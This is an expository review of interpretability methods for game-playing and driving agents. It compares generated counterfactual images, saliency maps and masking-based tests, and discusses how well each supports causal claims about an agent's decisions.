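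Other methods constrain the edit differently. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) first uses a heat-map technique to determine the smallest region that has to change, then has the diffusion model redraw it. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier into the generator so that concepts people can name guide the edit.

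Guo and colleagues write that counterfactual images "uncover the causal factors behind model decisions". They also acknowledge that the field generally has no correct answers to compare its images with, which makes the causal claim hard to validate. An image can be sharp, stay close to the original and change the decision, but still mislead people about the reason for that decision.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

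Olson and colleagues created a case with a known answer. They trained a second Space Invaders agent with the part of the screen containing its own ship masked. It needed 160 million game steps of training, but it eventually scored about as well as the normal agent, and people couldn't pick it out by watching it play. Other kinds of blindness were too obvious. For example, an agent that could see only half of the screen played only in that half.

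In the pictures generated for the blind agent, the ship never moved. To test whether people would notice, the researchers recruited 60 participants who were not experts in machine learning. Each participant played the game, watched a video of both agents, and guessed which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers.

The participants then studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent. Next to each was a changed scene in which the agent would act differently, with the differences highlighted. Half of the participants saw generated scenes, while the rest saw the real frame, out of 25 million recorded, that was most similar in the agent's latent space. For each screenshot, all participants marked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. At the end, they saw a tally of their answers and guessed again.

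| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes: chose the blind agent | 57% | 90% |
| Generated scenes: also named the ship | 0% | 60% |
| Real frames: chose the blind agent | 63% | 47% |
| Real frames: also named the ship | 0% | 17% |

Guessing both the agent and the object at random would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the real frames hardly helped. They were perfectly realistic but often far from the original scene, and they often showed the ship in a different place even though the blind agent could not have responded to it. The generated scenes were a little less realistic but much closer to the original, so the result supports requiring the change to be small.

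It is also some evidence that the generator did not reproduce every correlation in the recordings. An agent that keeps moving left ends up on the left of the screen, so the ship's position was probably correlated with the blind agent's actions. The generator could have used that correlation, but it left the ship where it was.

However, the participants saw that an object never changed in ten pictures and concluded that the agent ignores it. Huber and colleagues note that for this task it is enough for the generator to leave one object unchanged while often changing others. People who see a single picture with the ghost removed and conclude that the agent was afraid of the ghost are instead inferring a cause from a change. The Space Invaders test didn't check whether the objects that changed were the reasons for the agent's actions.

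### The replication and the Pacman study

Huber and colleagues applied their own method to the same two Space Invaders agents. In their example pictures, the ship again stays in place for the blind agent and changes for the normal one. They present these pictures as an illustration and did not repeat the user study with these agents.

Their user study instead tested whether counterfactual images help people understand different strategies. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One used the game's normal scoring, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points, one gained points only for power pills, and one gained a point for every step it survived. The researchers analysed the answers of 81 people, who saw five situations per agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. A correct answer earned one point, for a maximum of three.

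People who saw only the original situations scored 0.80 on average. Those who also saw pictures made with Olson and colleagues' method scored 1.18, and those who saw Huber and colleagues' pictures scored 1.65. But neither kind of picture helped people decide which agent would collect more points or survive longer.

The correct answers are less certain here than in the ship test. Masking the ship guarantees that an agent can't see it, but rewarding survival only makes it likely that an agent watches the ghosts. The agent could instead learn to survive by keeping to certain corridors.

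### Giving the picture back to the agent

The most basic check on a counterfactual image is to show it to the agent and see whether the agent takes the intended action. Huber and colleagues did this for both methods. The table gives the percentage of images for which the agent did so.

| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | Huber and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, normal scoring | 28% | 59% |
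| Pacman, power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pacman, survival | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 17% | 53% |

Picking one of the six Space Invaders actions at random would give the intended one about 17% of the time. The method that exposed the blind agent so well therefore did no better than chance at producing the intended action. The other method fails for roughly half of its Pacman pictures, so only running the agent on a scene without the ghost can show whether it would turn right there.

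These rates may be too low. The agents take in four successive frames, but both methods generate only one. Huber and colleagues showed the agent four copies of it, so nothing appeared to move. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by generating all four frames. It also trains the generator with a penalty, −log π(a′ | s′), which grows as the agent's policy π becomes less likely to choose the intended action a′ in the generated scene s′. In a simulated highway, at least 98.9% of the generated scenes produced the intended action for each of three agents. In Space Invaders, the rate was only 46% to 57%.

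A high rate of producing the intended action is not sufficient either. When Samadi and colleagues tested Olson and colleagues' method on their own three Space Invaders agents, it produced the intended action every time for two of them, but it kept generating the same scenes. A stock scene that always makes the agent move left explains very little about why the agent moved right in a different scene.

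The low rates also limit what we can learn from the user studies. People understood the Pacman agents somewhat better after seeing Olson and colleagues' pictures, although at most 28% of such pictures produced the intended action. Pictures can evidently give people a fair idea of an agent's general habits even if most of them are wrong about the particular choice.

### Restoring one change at a time

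Even if the agent takes the new action, the edited picture may differ from the original in several ways, and we can't tell from the action which of them mattered. In a Pong example that Samadi and colleagues show, Olson and colleagues' method drew a second paddle, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. Samadi and colleagues' own method makes cleaner edits, but to make one highway agent choose "slower" instead of "faster", it surrounded the agent's car with other vehicles in all lanes, when the vehicle in front might have been enough.

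In Olson and colleagues' tutorial, participants saw a picture in which a self-driving car goes straight instead of turning right. A tree has fallen across the side road, and the car has also moved past the junction. The facilitator explained that both changes influence the decision. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the picture, because either change alone could have been enough.

A researcher can find which changes were necessary by undoing them one at a time. They put one object in the generated scene back as it was and run the policy again. If the original action returns, that change was necessary for the new action in this scene. If the new action stays, they leave the object restored and go on to the next one. They repeat this until every remaining change is necessary. The blobs in *OCTET* should make this fairly easy, since the researcher can reset one blob to its original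 values and let the generator redraw the scene. With other methods, the researcher has to paste the object back, and this further edit may leave traces.

This check can find causes that removing one object at a time misses. If either of two pedestrians is enough to make a car stop, the nearest scene in which the car drives on has neither pedestrian. Putting either one back makes the car stop again, so the check correctly shows that the car responds to both.

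But the answer can depend on the order in which we undo the changes. Suppose another car slows only when there is a vehicle ahead and the road is wet, and the generator has removed the vehicle and dried the road. If we put the vehicle back first, the car still drives on, so we conclude that drying the road was the necessary change. If we make the road wet first, we conclude that removing the vehicle was. Each finding is correct but incomplete. A crossed test, which tries every combination, would show this, but it takes 2ⁿ pictures for n changes.

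*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) avoids the problem by allowing at most one edit per scene. A vision-language model proposes the edit from a fixed list of types, a diffusion model draws it, and the researchers trace its effect through the driving network's internal features to the planned path. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the method is again testing a chosen edit, so it can only identify causes that the listed types cover.

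### Learning which scenes go with which action

The generators from Olson and colleagues and from Huber and colleagues learn from recorded play. They learn what scenes look like when the agent moves right, but this doesn't teach them what makes it move right.

Suppose a driving model responds only to traffic lights. In its recordings, there is usually a stationary car ahead when the light is red, and seldom one when it is green. A generator that has to turn a "stop" scene into a "go" scene will probably make the light green and also remove the car, because "go" scenes seldom contain one. The model drives on when shown this picture, so the picture passes the basic check, but a viewer may conclude that the model had stopped for the car.

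Restoring the changes one at a time gives the right answer here. The model drives on when the car is back and the light is still green, and it stops when the light is red again and the car is still gone, so the light made the difference. This works only because somebody can identify the car and the light as separate changes. If the generator also altered something nobody noticed, such as the light's reflection on the road, nobody would think to restore it.

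Better recordings also help. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random 20% of the time so that it reached more varied situations, but left the random actions out of the training data. They also removed duplicate frames and balanced the number of frames for each action. When they skipped these steps for one Pacman agent, the share of pictures that produced the intended action fell from 59% to 45%.

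Searching with the policy itself, as *OCTET* does, reduces the problem because the search no longer depends only on what the scenes in each group look like. Some of the problem remains because the generator also reproduces correlations from its training data. If that data contains few red lights without a stationary car, it may be difficult to generate one without the other.

### More than one nearest scene

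Even a perfect generator has to select from several possible counterfactuals for the same decision. Zemni and colleagues show a street scene where the model predicts that going left is possible. In one generated picture, the parked cars on the left are closer, and the prediction flips. When the user restricts the search to a yellow car, moving that car to the left also flips it. When the user restricts the search to the road, adding a double line has the same effect. Each picture is a valid counterfactual, but none of them identifies *the* cause.

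The example also shows a difference between adding and removing things. If the agent changes course when a ghost is removed, the ghost may be the reason for the original choice. Adding a double line shows that the model would respond to such a line, but the original street had none. If the absence of a double line counts as a reason the model allowed a left turn, so does the absence of a wall, a ditch or a parade.

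For small games, one can list every minimal change. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, describe a scene by named variables instead of pixels and search outwards from the current state, one small step at a time. In one example, a taxi is at its passenger's location, and the agent chooses to pick the passenger up. Moving the taxi one square changes the action, and so does moving the passenger to another landmark. Both changes are minimal because each counts as a single step. Changing the passenger's destination does not affect the action, which makes sense because the destination shouldn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi.

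Whether an edit is minimal depends on the distance measure. Elashkin and Grumberg count any change of landmark as one step, however far away the new landmark is. If they counted the squares between landmarks, moving the passenger would be a larger change than moving the taxi and would no longer be minimal. The policy would be the same, but the explanation would include only the taxi's position.

A counterfactual image can also mislead when two actions are nearly tied. In another highway example from Samadi and colleagues, a car appears in the right-hand lane and the agent switches from "faster" to "idle". A reader who sees only the two pictures would think the agent had slowed down for the car, but it was already at top speed and gave both actions the same probability.

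A supporter can reply with a weaker claim, that the picture shows one change that would have been enough to change the agent's choice. This claim is useful, and it is true of every picture that passes the basic check. A stronger claim requires generating many pictures for the same scene and seeing what they have in common. The ghost is a much stronger candidate for the cause if it disappears from all of them than if it disappears from one in five.

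Rerunning the generator may not produce enough variety. Guo and colleagues ran three methods on photographs of faces, varying the random noise between runs, and measured how much the results differed. The average difference was 0.21 for DiME, 0.04 for their own method and 0.02 for another recent one. They attribute DiME's variety largely to irrelevant background changes, which is plausible. But a method that keeps producing nearly the same picture may be missing other changes that would work equally well.

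### What the generator cannot change

An object may stay the same in every picture because the policy ignores it, or because the generator can't change it. STEEX, an earlier method for explaining driving models, always kept the layout of the street fixed, so, as Zemni and colleagues point out, it could never show that an object's position mattered. Someone who saw only its pictures might conclude that the driving model responds to colours but not to the positions of cars.

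Saliency maps can impose similar limits. Samadi and colleagues penalize their generator for changing pixels that a saliency map marks as unimportant. If the map misses the ball in Pong, the generator will tend to leave the ball unchanged. The agreement between the map and the edited image is then not independent evidence that the ball is irrelevant, because the map helped produce the image.

The opposite error occurs with small objects. Olson and colleagues found that shots in Space Invaders sometimes disappeared from their pictures only because the generator had trouble drawing them. They reduced but did not eliminate the problem by ignoring tiny errors in the background during training, so that the background's many pixels no longer outweighed the few that make up a shot. When a shot is missing, it may look as if the agent had been dodging it.

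Comparing the blind agent with a normal one can help tell these cases apart. The ship does move in the pictures for the normal Space Invaders agent, so this kind of generator can move it. That makes it more likely that the ship stayed still for the blind agent because the agent couldn't see it. The comparison is imperfect because Olson and colleagues trained a separate generator for each agent and used a stronger setting for the blind one to make the changes visible. But the stronger setting should have made it easier for the ship to move, which slightly strengthens their conclusion.

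Researchers usually don't have a second agent with a known defect. They can instead directly move or erase the object that the generator left unchanged and see whether the policy's action changes. If it does, the policy uses the object and the generator failed to reveal this.

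## The view that these pictures supply hypotheses and not explanations

Some researchers think that a saliency map or a generated scene only suggests a cause, and that a separate experiment should always test the suggestion. The position goes back to Atrey and colleagues, who studied saliency maps of game agents and concluded that the maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". They argue from a causal diagram, a survey of published claims and three case studies. The diagram and the survey hold up fairly well, but the case studies do not fully support the conclusion, mainly because they measure the map more than the agent's choice.

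### Where a pixel edit enters the process

Atrey and colleagues describe a chain from game state to pixels to scores to action. Normally, the game state is the only cause of the image. A function F, the game's drawing routine, turns the positions of the ball, the paddle and the bricks into pixels. When a saliency method edits the pixels, the edit becomes a second cause of the image.

F might never produce the edited image. For example, no state of Breakout produces an image with a blurred ball. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such an image may not be well defined. They instead edit the game state and use F to generate the image. They did this with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object.

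The objection is more serious for some edits than for others. The network receives only pixels, so how an image was made can't affect its output. If someone paints an alien black against a black sky, the frame may be identical to the one the game would draw without that alien, in which case the network's output will also be the same.

Painting an object out of the image and deleting it from the game state have different effects when the agent keeps playing. A painted-out alien can still shoot the player, and the researcher has to paint it out again in every frame. An alien deleted from the game state stays gone and fires no more shots. Editing the state is therefore better for studying longer stretches of behaviour, but it requires a simulator, so researchers can't do it with recorded video of a real street. Atrey and colleagues accept that pixel edits can sometimes replace state edits, and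 say that pixel edits could produce all their Breakout changes.

### Three classes of edit

Atrey and colleagues sort edits by what changes along with the pixels.

| Class | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Change | Moving the player to a new position |

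The last two classes depend on which concepts the researcher has in mind. Mirroring a Breakout screen preserves the concept "a tunnel through the bricks", but not "a tunnel on the left". Atrey and colleagues argue that most of the edits used to make saliency maps are distortions. Such an edit can show that some pixels matter, but not that the network treats them as a tunnel or an enemy.

In research on causal models, a "fat-hand" edit is one that is meant to change one thing but changes others as well. The table doesn't quite capture this. Suppose we delete an enemy, and nothing else, to find out whether it makes the agent turn. The game state and the concept of interest both change, so the edit would count as fat-hand under the table's definitions, although it is the cleanest possible test of the question. The classes suit the experiments that Atrey and colleagues had in mind, where the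 edit should leave a concept unchanged. To test whether an action depends on an object, a researcher has to change the concept on purpose, and the concern is whether any *other* concepts change with it.

### The evidence behind 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers that cited work introducing one of four kinds of saliency map. In 11 of them they found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

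Two of the three tests are from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara. Their visualizations suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorized positions, so they added a pellet right next to a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangle of enemy ships, and the agent kept trying to shoot from the left and failed to clear them. In the third test, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its submarine ran low on oxygen. They watched it play more games and found that it died mostly of suffocation.

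These tests are simple, and many of the other claims could have been tested in similar ways. For example, one paper reports that a racing agent recognizes dawn by the grey sky and orange mountains and gets ready for the next race. A researcher could recolour the sky in a simulator and see whether the agent still gets ready.

Atrey and colleagues also complain that some claims are unfalsifiable, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it. This seems a little harsh. The claim is vague, but one could test it by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place and checking whether the agent acts the same way.

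The 7% figure depends heavily on one group's habits, because 17 of the 46 claims listed in the appendix come from a single paper. If we count papers instead, two of the 11 tested at least one claim. The list also leaves out the hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, which tested their blur-based maps against a known answer, but it includes eight interpretations from the same paper, none of which was tested separately.

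### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template with three blanks. In slightly different words, it reads:

*[Objects X] are bright on the map, so the agent has learned [representation R], which leads to [behaviour B].*

In Breakout, someone reasoning this way would conclude from bright bricks in the picture that the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel, and that this leads it to steer the ball there. A ball that gets through a tunnel can destroy many bricks from above, and people often say that trained agents aim for this.

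The test assumes that if the agent has learned to recognize tunnels, a tunnel should be about equally bright on the map wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues therefore move things in ToyBox and measure the average brightness in a box around the object. They do this for maps made by blurring, by removing objects, and by calculating how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel (Jacobian maps).

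The template contains two inferences, one from the map to the representation and another from the representation to the behaviour. Checking the brightness of a moved object mostly tests the first inference.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which the tunnel was bright and shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained this. To test that, Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle to the far left and, in another version, mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together. The pattern around the tunnel still differed from the original.

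This is good evidence that the bright spot did not simply mean "tunnel" and that its brightness depended on the tunnel's location. It is much weaker evidence about aiming, because they didn't report where the agent then moved its paddle. An agent could aim at tunnels in the usual place and ignore them elsewhere. They rightly conclude only that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

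### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player travels along a grid of paths and has to avoid enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as bright as the player in these pictures. The game unfolds the same way every time, so the agent might have learned which move to make at each score.

They overwrote the displayed score in four ways and compared the first 1,000 steps with an unedited game. The correlations below are between the difference in reward and the difference in the score's brightness.

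| What they did to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Set it to a random number up to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed it at one number up to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and subtracted 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four manipulations changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. Atrey and colleagues single out as harmful the two in which the score jumped. But the score's brightness in the maps followed nearly the same course as in the unedited game, so maps that look alike can accompany quite different play.

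Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations for object maps is statistically significant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three. These p-values don't show that the maps are reliable, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. They are also hard to interpret because successive moments in a game are not independent. When an agent died early, the researchers froze its reward and set the brightness to zero for the remaining steps. The differences in reward and brightness then grow together, which could by itself produce some positive correlation.

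Changing the displayed score did change the agent's play, so the policy responded to the score, as the bright region in the maps suggested, but the maps didn't show how. If the agent looked up its moves by the score, a frozen score should have confused it about as badly as a random one. Instead, the jumping scores stood out as harmful, which fits an agent thrown off by sudden changes in those pixels at least as well as one that looks up its moves.

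### Moving the enemies

The last case study returns to the impression that approaching enemies light up in Amidar. The hypothesis is that the agent avoids nearby enemies because it has learned to identify them. Atrey and colleagues measured the enemies' distance and brightness in normal play, then moved the enemies closer and farther away in the simulator. The table gives the correlations between distance and brightness. A negative number means that closer enemies are brighter.

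| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The impression was mostly wrong for the object maps. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, since Atrey and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.35, which would be impossible for a correlation that strong over 1,000 frames. If so, only enemy 4 was clearly brighter when close. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the fitted lines had slopes between −0.033 and 0.013, and none differed significantly from zero.

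The blur maps are a better example, although Atrey and colleagues put them in the appendix and describe them as showing no correlation. In normal play, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, so the impression was right. But the relation largely disappeared when Atrey and colleagues set the distance themselves. Something else that varies with distance in normal play, such as the part of the board or the stage of the game, may have produced the relation.

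However, the evidence from the moved enemies is weaker than it looks. The p-values for the object maps imply only about 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5, which is enough to rule out a correlation as strong as −0.3 but not one of −0.1. For the Jacobian maps, every number under intervention is exactly zero, including the p-values, which looks more like a failed measurement than a finding of no effect.

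Even a perfect null result would not settle whether the agent avoids enemies, because Atrey and colleagues measured how bright the moved enemies were in the saliency maps, not whether the agent turned away from them. An agent that responds equally to enemies at all distances would also produce a null result.

Most of this evidence has the same gap. The case studies test whether brightness stays with a concept or tracks it, whereas "it swerved because of the car" is a claim that the action would change without the car. Atrey and colleagues also measured what the agent did next only in the score experiment, and the bright object mattered there. Their results justify distrust of the explanations people draw from the maps, but they don't show that bright objects are generally irrelevant to the agent's choices.

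### States the agent has never met

Editing the simulator's state avoids unnatural pixels, but the resulting scene can still be unfamiliar to the agent. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, including Atrey and Jensen, 2018) had already shown how much this matters. It distinguishes the states an agent reaches by following its own policy, other states the agent could reach by acting differently, and "unreachable" states, which are valid in the game although no sequence of moves leads to them.

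Researchers built their own Amidar simulator and filled in one stretch of path before the game began. The player's task is to fill in all the paths, so this should have made the level slightly easier. Instead, the trained agent collected about a tenth of its usual reward. When they filled in up to four stretches or started the player in a different place, the agent mostly stood still. Agents trained on the altered boards from the beginning earned 77% and 90% of the normal agent's reward, so the boards were not too hard to play.

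If a researcher moves an object in a simulator and the agent acts differently, the agent may be reacting to an unfamiliar scene and not to that object. The score experiment has this problem because no game of Amidar starts with 3,000 points. Unfamiliarity can also hide an effect, because an agent that freezes in any unfamiliar state will do the same thing whether the enemy is near or far.

Researchers can check whether an edited state is unfamiliar to the agent. Witty and colleagues compared activity in the network's last layer between test states and training states, and the agent did worst in the states farthest from any it had seen. This distance could be used to discard edits that are too strange. Witty and colleagues also trained an agent that made 50 random moves at the start of each game, which nearly doubled its reward on the altered boards. Repeating an edit on such an agent would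 help show whether unfamiliarity was the problem, though the agent would have a different policy from the original.

### Replies from researchers who use the maps

The use of saliency maps to find leads was never in dispute, and Atrey and colleagues recommend them for it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a case in which a Ms. Pacman agent played badly and saliency maps suggested that it was not attending to the ghosts. That is a useful lead for someone trying to repair the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic also point out a limitation of saliency maps, which cover only the current state and leave out the agent's plan, its goal and outside events.

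A more direct reply is that Atrey and colleagues judged the maps by the wrong standard. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object that both the hypotheses and the checks rely on manual inspection. This is fair for the hypotheses, which came from watching the maps, but less so for the checks, since Atrey and colleagues calculated brightness for Amidar. Huber, Limmer and André propose testing whether a map correctly ranks the pixels by their influence on the agent. They hide the whole image, then uncover it about 1.2% at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the ranking is correct, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly.

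The tests covered five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games, and no method did well throughout. On Pac-Man, for example, SARFA scored 1.70 when black pixels hid the image, compared with 0.06 for random maps. When random noise was used instead, SARFA scored −0.74 and random maps −0.22. So this defence gives the maps only partial support, and only for the claim that certain pixels affect the output.

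Their study does suggest why the score lights up in these pictures. The agents they tested choose by Q values, which reflect the agent's general prospects as well as its preference between actions. The score is a good indicator of the agent's situation but may have no bearing on which way it turns. SARFA isolates the effect on the chosen action, and none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. A bright score can therefore reflect the agent's prospects rather than its choice. This can't fully explain the bright score in Amidar, however, because the agent's play there changed with the score.

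The most persuasive defence accepts the criticism and adds the missing experiments. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the brightness on each object over many frames and follow it through training. They state that these profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses an object, so they also change the game and measure the agent's performance:

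Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal

Here r is the average reward over ten games. An agent whose reward falls from 400 to 20 has a Δr of −0.95.

In Breakout, the pictures for agents trained with two related methods, DQN and QR-DQN, had about 60% of their brightness on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, with Δr approaching −1, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so it is unlikely that they fail whenever something on the screen looks new.

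The maps thus predicted which agents would fail, which is more than Atrey and colleagues' results would suggest. But recolouring leaves the bricks in place, so it tests whether an agent depends on their colour, not on their presence. An A2C agent that ignores the colour may still use the bricks' position. The comparison also covers only four training methods, which differ in many ways besides how bright the bricks are in their maps.

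In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The maps showed that the agents still responded to it. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, agents most often went for the ball that had been brighter, and swapping the colours of the balls did not change this. The map led to a prediction that the agents' behaviour could have contradicted.

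Researchers who generate counterfactual images have taken the criticism as support for their own approach. Olson and colleagues describe it as a negative result for saliency maps "by themselves". But the criticism applies equally to counterfactual images, such as a generated scene from which a ghost has disappeared.

### Whether researchers now test their claims more often

There seems to be no later count to compare with the 7%. Beylier and colleagues still cited that figure in November 2025 and wrote that researchers rarely test such interpretations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) found that, of 238 papers on explaining agents trained by trial and error, 55 compared their method with other explanation methods and 55 included a user study. Neither number measures how often people test a claim about a particular agent, and the survey includes no papers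 from after 2024.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, also describe the problem as unsolved. They point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the hint-pixel experiment. As a step towards a better standard, they rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can trace how the game's program and memory produce each pixel. Their versions match the reference emulator exactly on 64 games. The rebuilt console makes the function F in Atrey and colleagues' diagram fully known, but the agent's network remains as opaque as before.

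Some papers from 2025 and 2026 do include such tests, including the one by Beylier and colleagues and the robot studies by Agrawal and colleagues and by Kim and Park. These examples show that the tests are practical, but not how common they have become, because a paper without one would probably not have been cited here.

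## Does the edit change only the obstacle?

When a researcher erases a parked van from an image and a driving model changes course, the van's absence is only one possible cause. The edit may have left a smudge unlike anything in the model's training images. If the output changes because the edit looks unnatural, and not because the object is gone, the change is called an *artefact*. The van's shadow may also still be on the road, or the inpainting model, which fills the gap with new background, may have added a cyclist. A researcher who says that the van mattered has to rule out these other causes, and checking that the edited image looks fine to a person is not enough to rule them out.

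### Networks that react to the patch

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and recorded how a standard network, ResNet-50, classified the results. In one example, the network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Across many photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes and crossword puzzles, which look rather like a picture full of black squares. The researchers called this distortion *missingness bias*.

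The answers flipped quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first, so a flip revealed little about the square just removed. They also tested LIME, a method that hides random parts of an image and estimates how much each part contributed to the answer. For ResNet-50, LIME explanations made with eight different fill colours agreed with one another hardly more than random explanations did.

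They proposed two remedies. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of separate patches, can simply leave some patches out, so nobody has to choose a fill. This kept its predictions much more stable. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares missing also helped, but it produces a different network, which is a serious drawback if the goal is to explain the existing one. When the object is an obstacle, leaving patches out is also a problem because it gives the network no information about that area, whereas the test has to show the area without a car. A cautious driver may well slow down when part of the view is missing.

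Recent work tries to correct the bias after the fact. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which a network correctly detects a tumour. When they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, the network switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer on masked and on original images:

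bias = D_KL(answer frequencies, masked ‖ answer frequencies, original)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a network finds a tumour in 50% of the original scans but in only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

MCal corrects the bias that masking introduces without changing the network. It adjusts the network's raw scores z with a linear formula, R(z) = Wz + b, and fits W and b so that the corrected answer on a masked image matches the network's answer on the original. With two possible answers, W and b contain only six numbers in total. The correction works better when W and b are fitted separately for each fraction of the image hidden. In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the model did, which suggests that the bias is often fairly superficial.

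Both the measure and the correction are hard to apply to a test of one obstacle. If masking changed ten answers from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten from "healthy" to "tumour", the frequency of each answer would stay the same, so the measured bias would be zero even though twenty answers had changed. The correction learns to restore the original answer regardless of what the mask covers. If the mask covers something the network relied on, the answer should change, and restoring the original could hide a real dependence.

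Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, looked at confidence instead. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. They hid varying amounts of each image and measured the calibration error of four classifiers. The table shows each classifier's largest error before and after their correction.

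| Network | Black fill | Black fill, corrected | Blur | Blur, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Blurring disrupts three of the networks much less than blacking out does, but it is no better for ResNet50. Researchers therefore can't pick a harmless fill from the literature and have to try several on the network they are studying.

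Their method, ReCalX, divides all the raw scores by a number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and T depends on how much of the image is hidden. They chose T using 2,000 perturbed images for each level of hiding. A single T chosen on intact images can increase the largest error, as it did for ViT with black fill (from 0.262 to 0.306). ReCalX also made explanations more stable under tiny changes to the image. However, dividing all scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. If a black patch makes a driving model switch from "go" to "stop", the model will still switch after the correction. ReCalX can therefore improve explanations built from probabilities, but researchers can't use it to determine whether a changed action was an artefact.

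### Estimating the artefact with masks from other images

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, try to measure the artefact instead of correcting it. They rank the pixels of each image with a saliency map, blur a growing share of them and record how much accuracy ResNet-50 loses. F is the accumulated loss when they blur the most important pixels first, and U is the loss when they start with the least important. They assume that each loss has one part due to missing information and another due to artefacts:

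F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A

To separate the parts, they repeat the experiment with the wrong masks. Each image gets the mask of a randomly chosen other image, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. The blurred areas have the same sort of shapes as before, but they no longer have anything to do with what the picture shows. The "important" and "unimportant" masks should now remove about the same amount of information, so any remaining difference between the two losses, F^s − U^s, should come from artefacts and equal F_A − U_A. Since U_A cannot be larger than U, it follows that

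F_A ≤ U + (F^s − U^s)

Blurring up to 40% of the pixels produced a loss of 17.3 when the pixels were ranked by SmoothGrad, a common kind of saliency map, and 8.1 when they were ranked at random. Artefacts could account for at most 1.0 of the first loss and 3.0 of the second. They were thus too small to explain why the better maps outperformed random rankings, but large enough to cast doubt on the comparison between SmoothGrad and a variant with a loss of 16.8.

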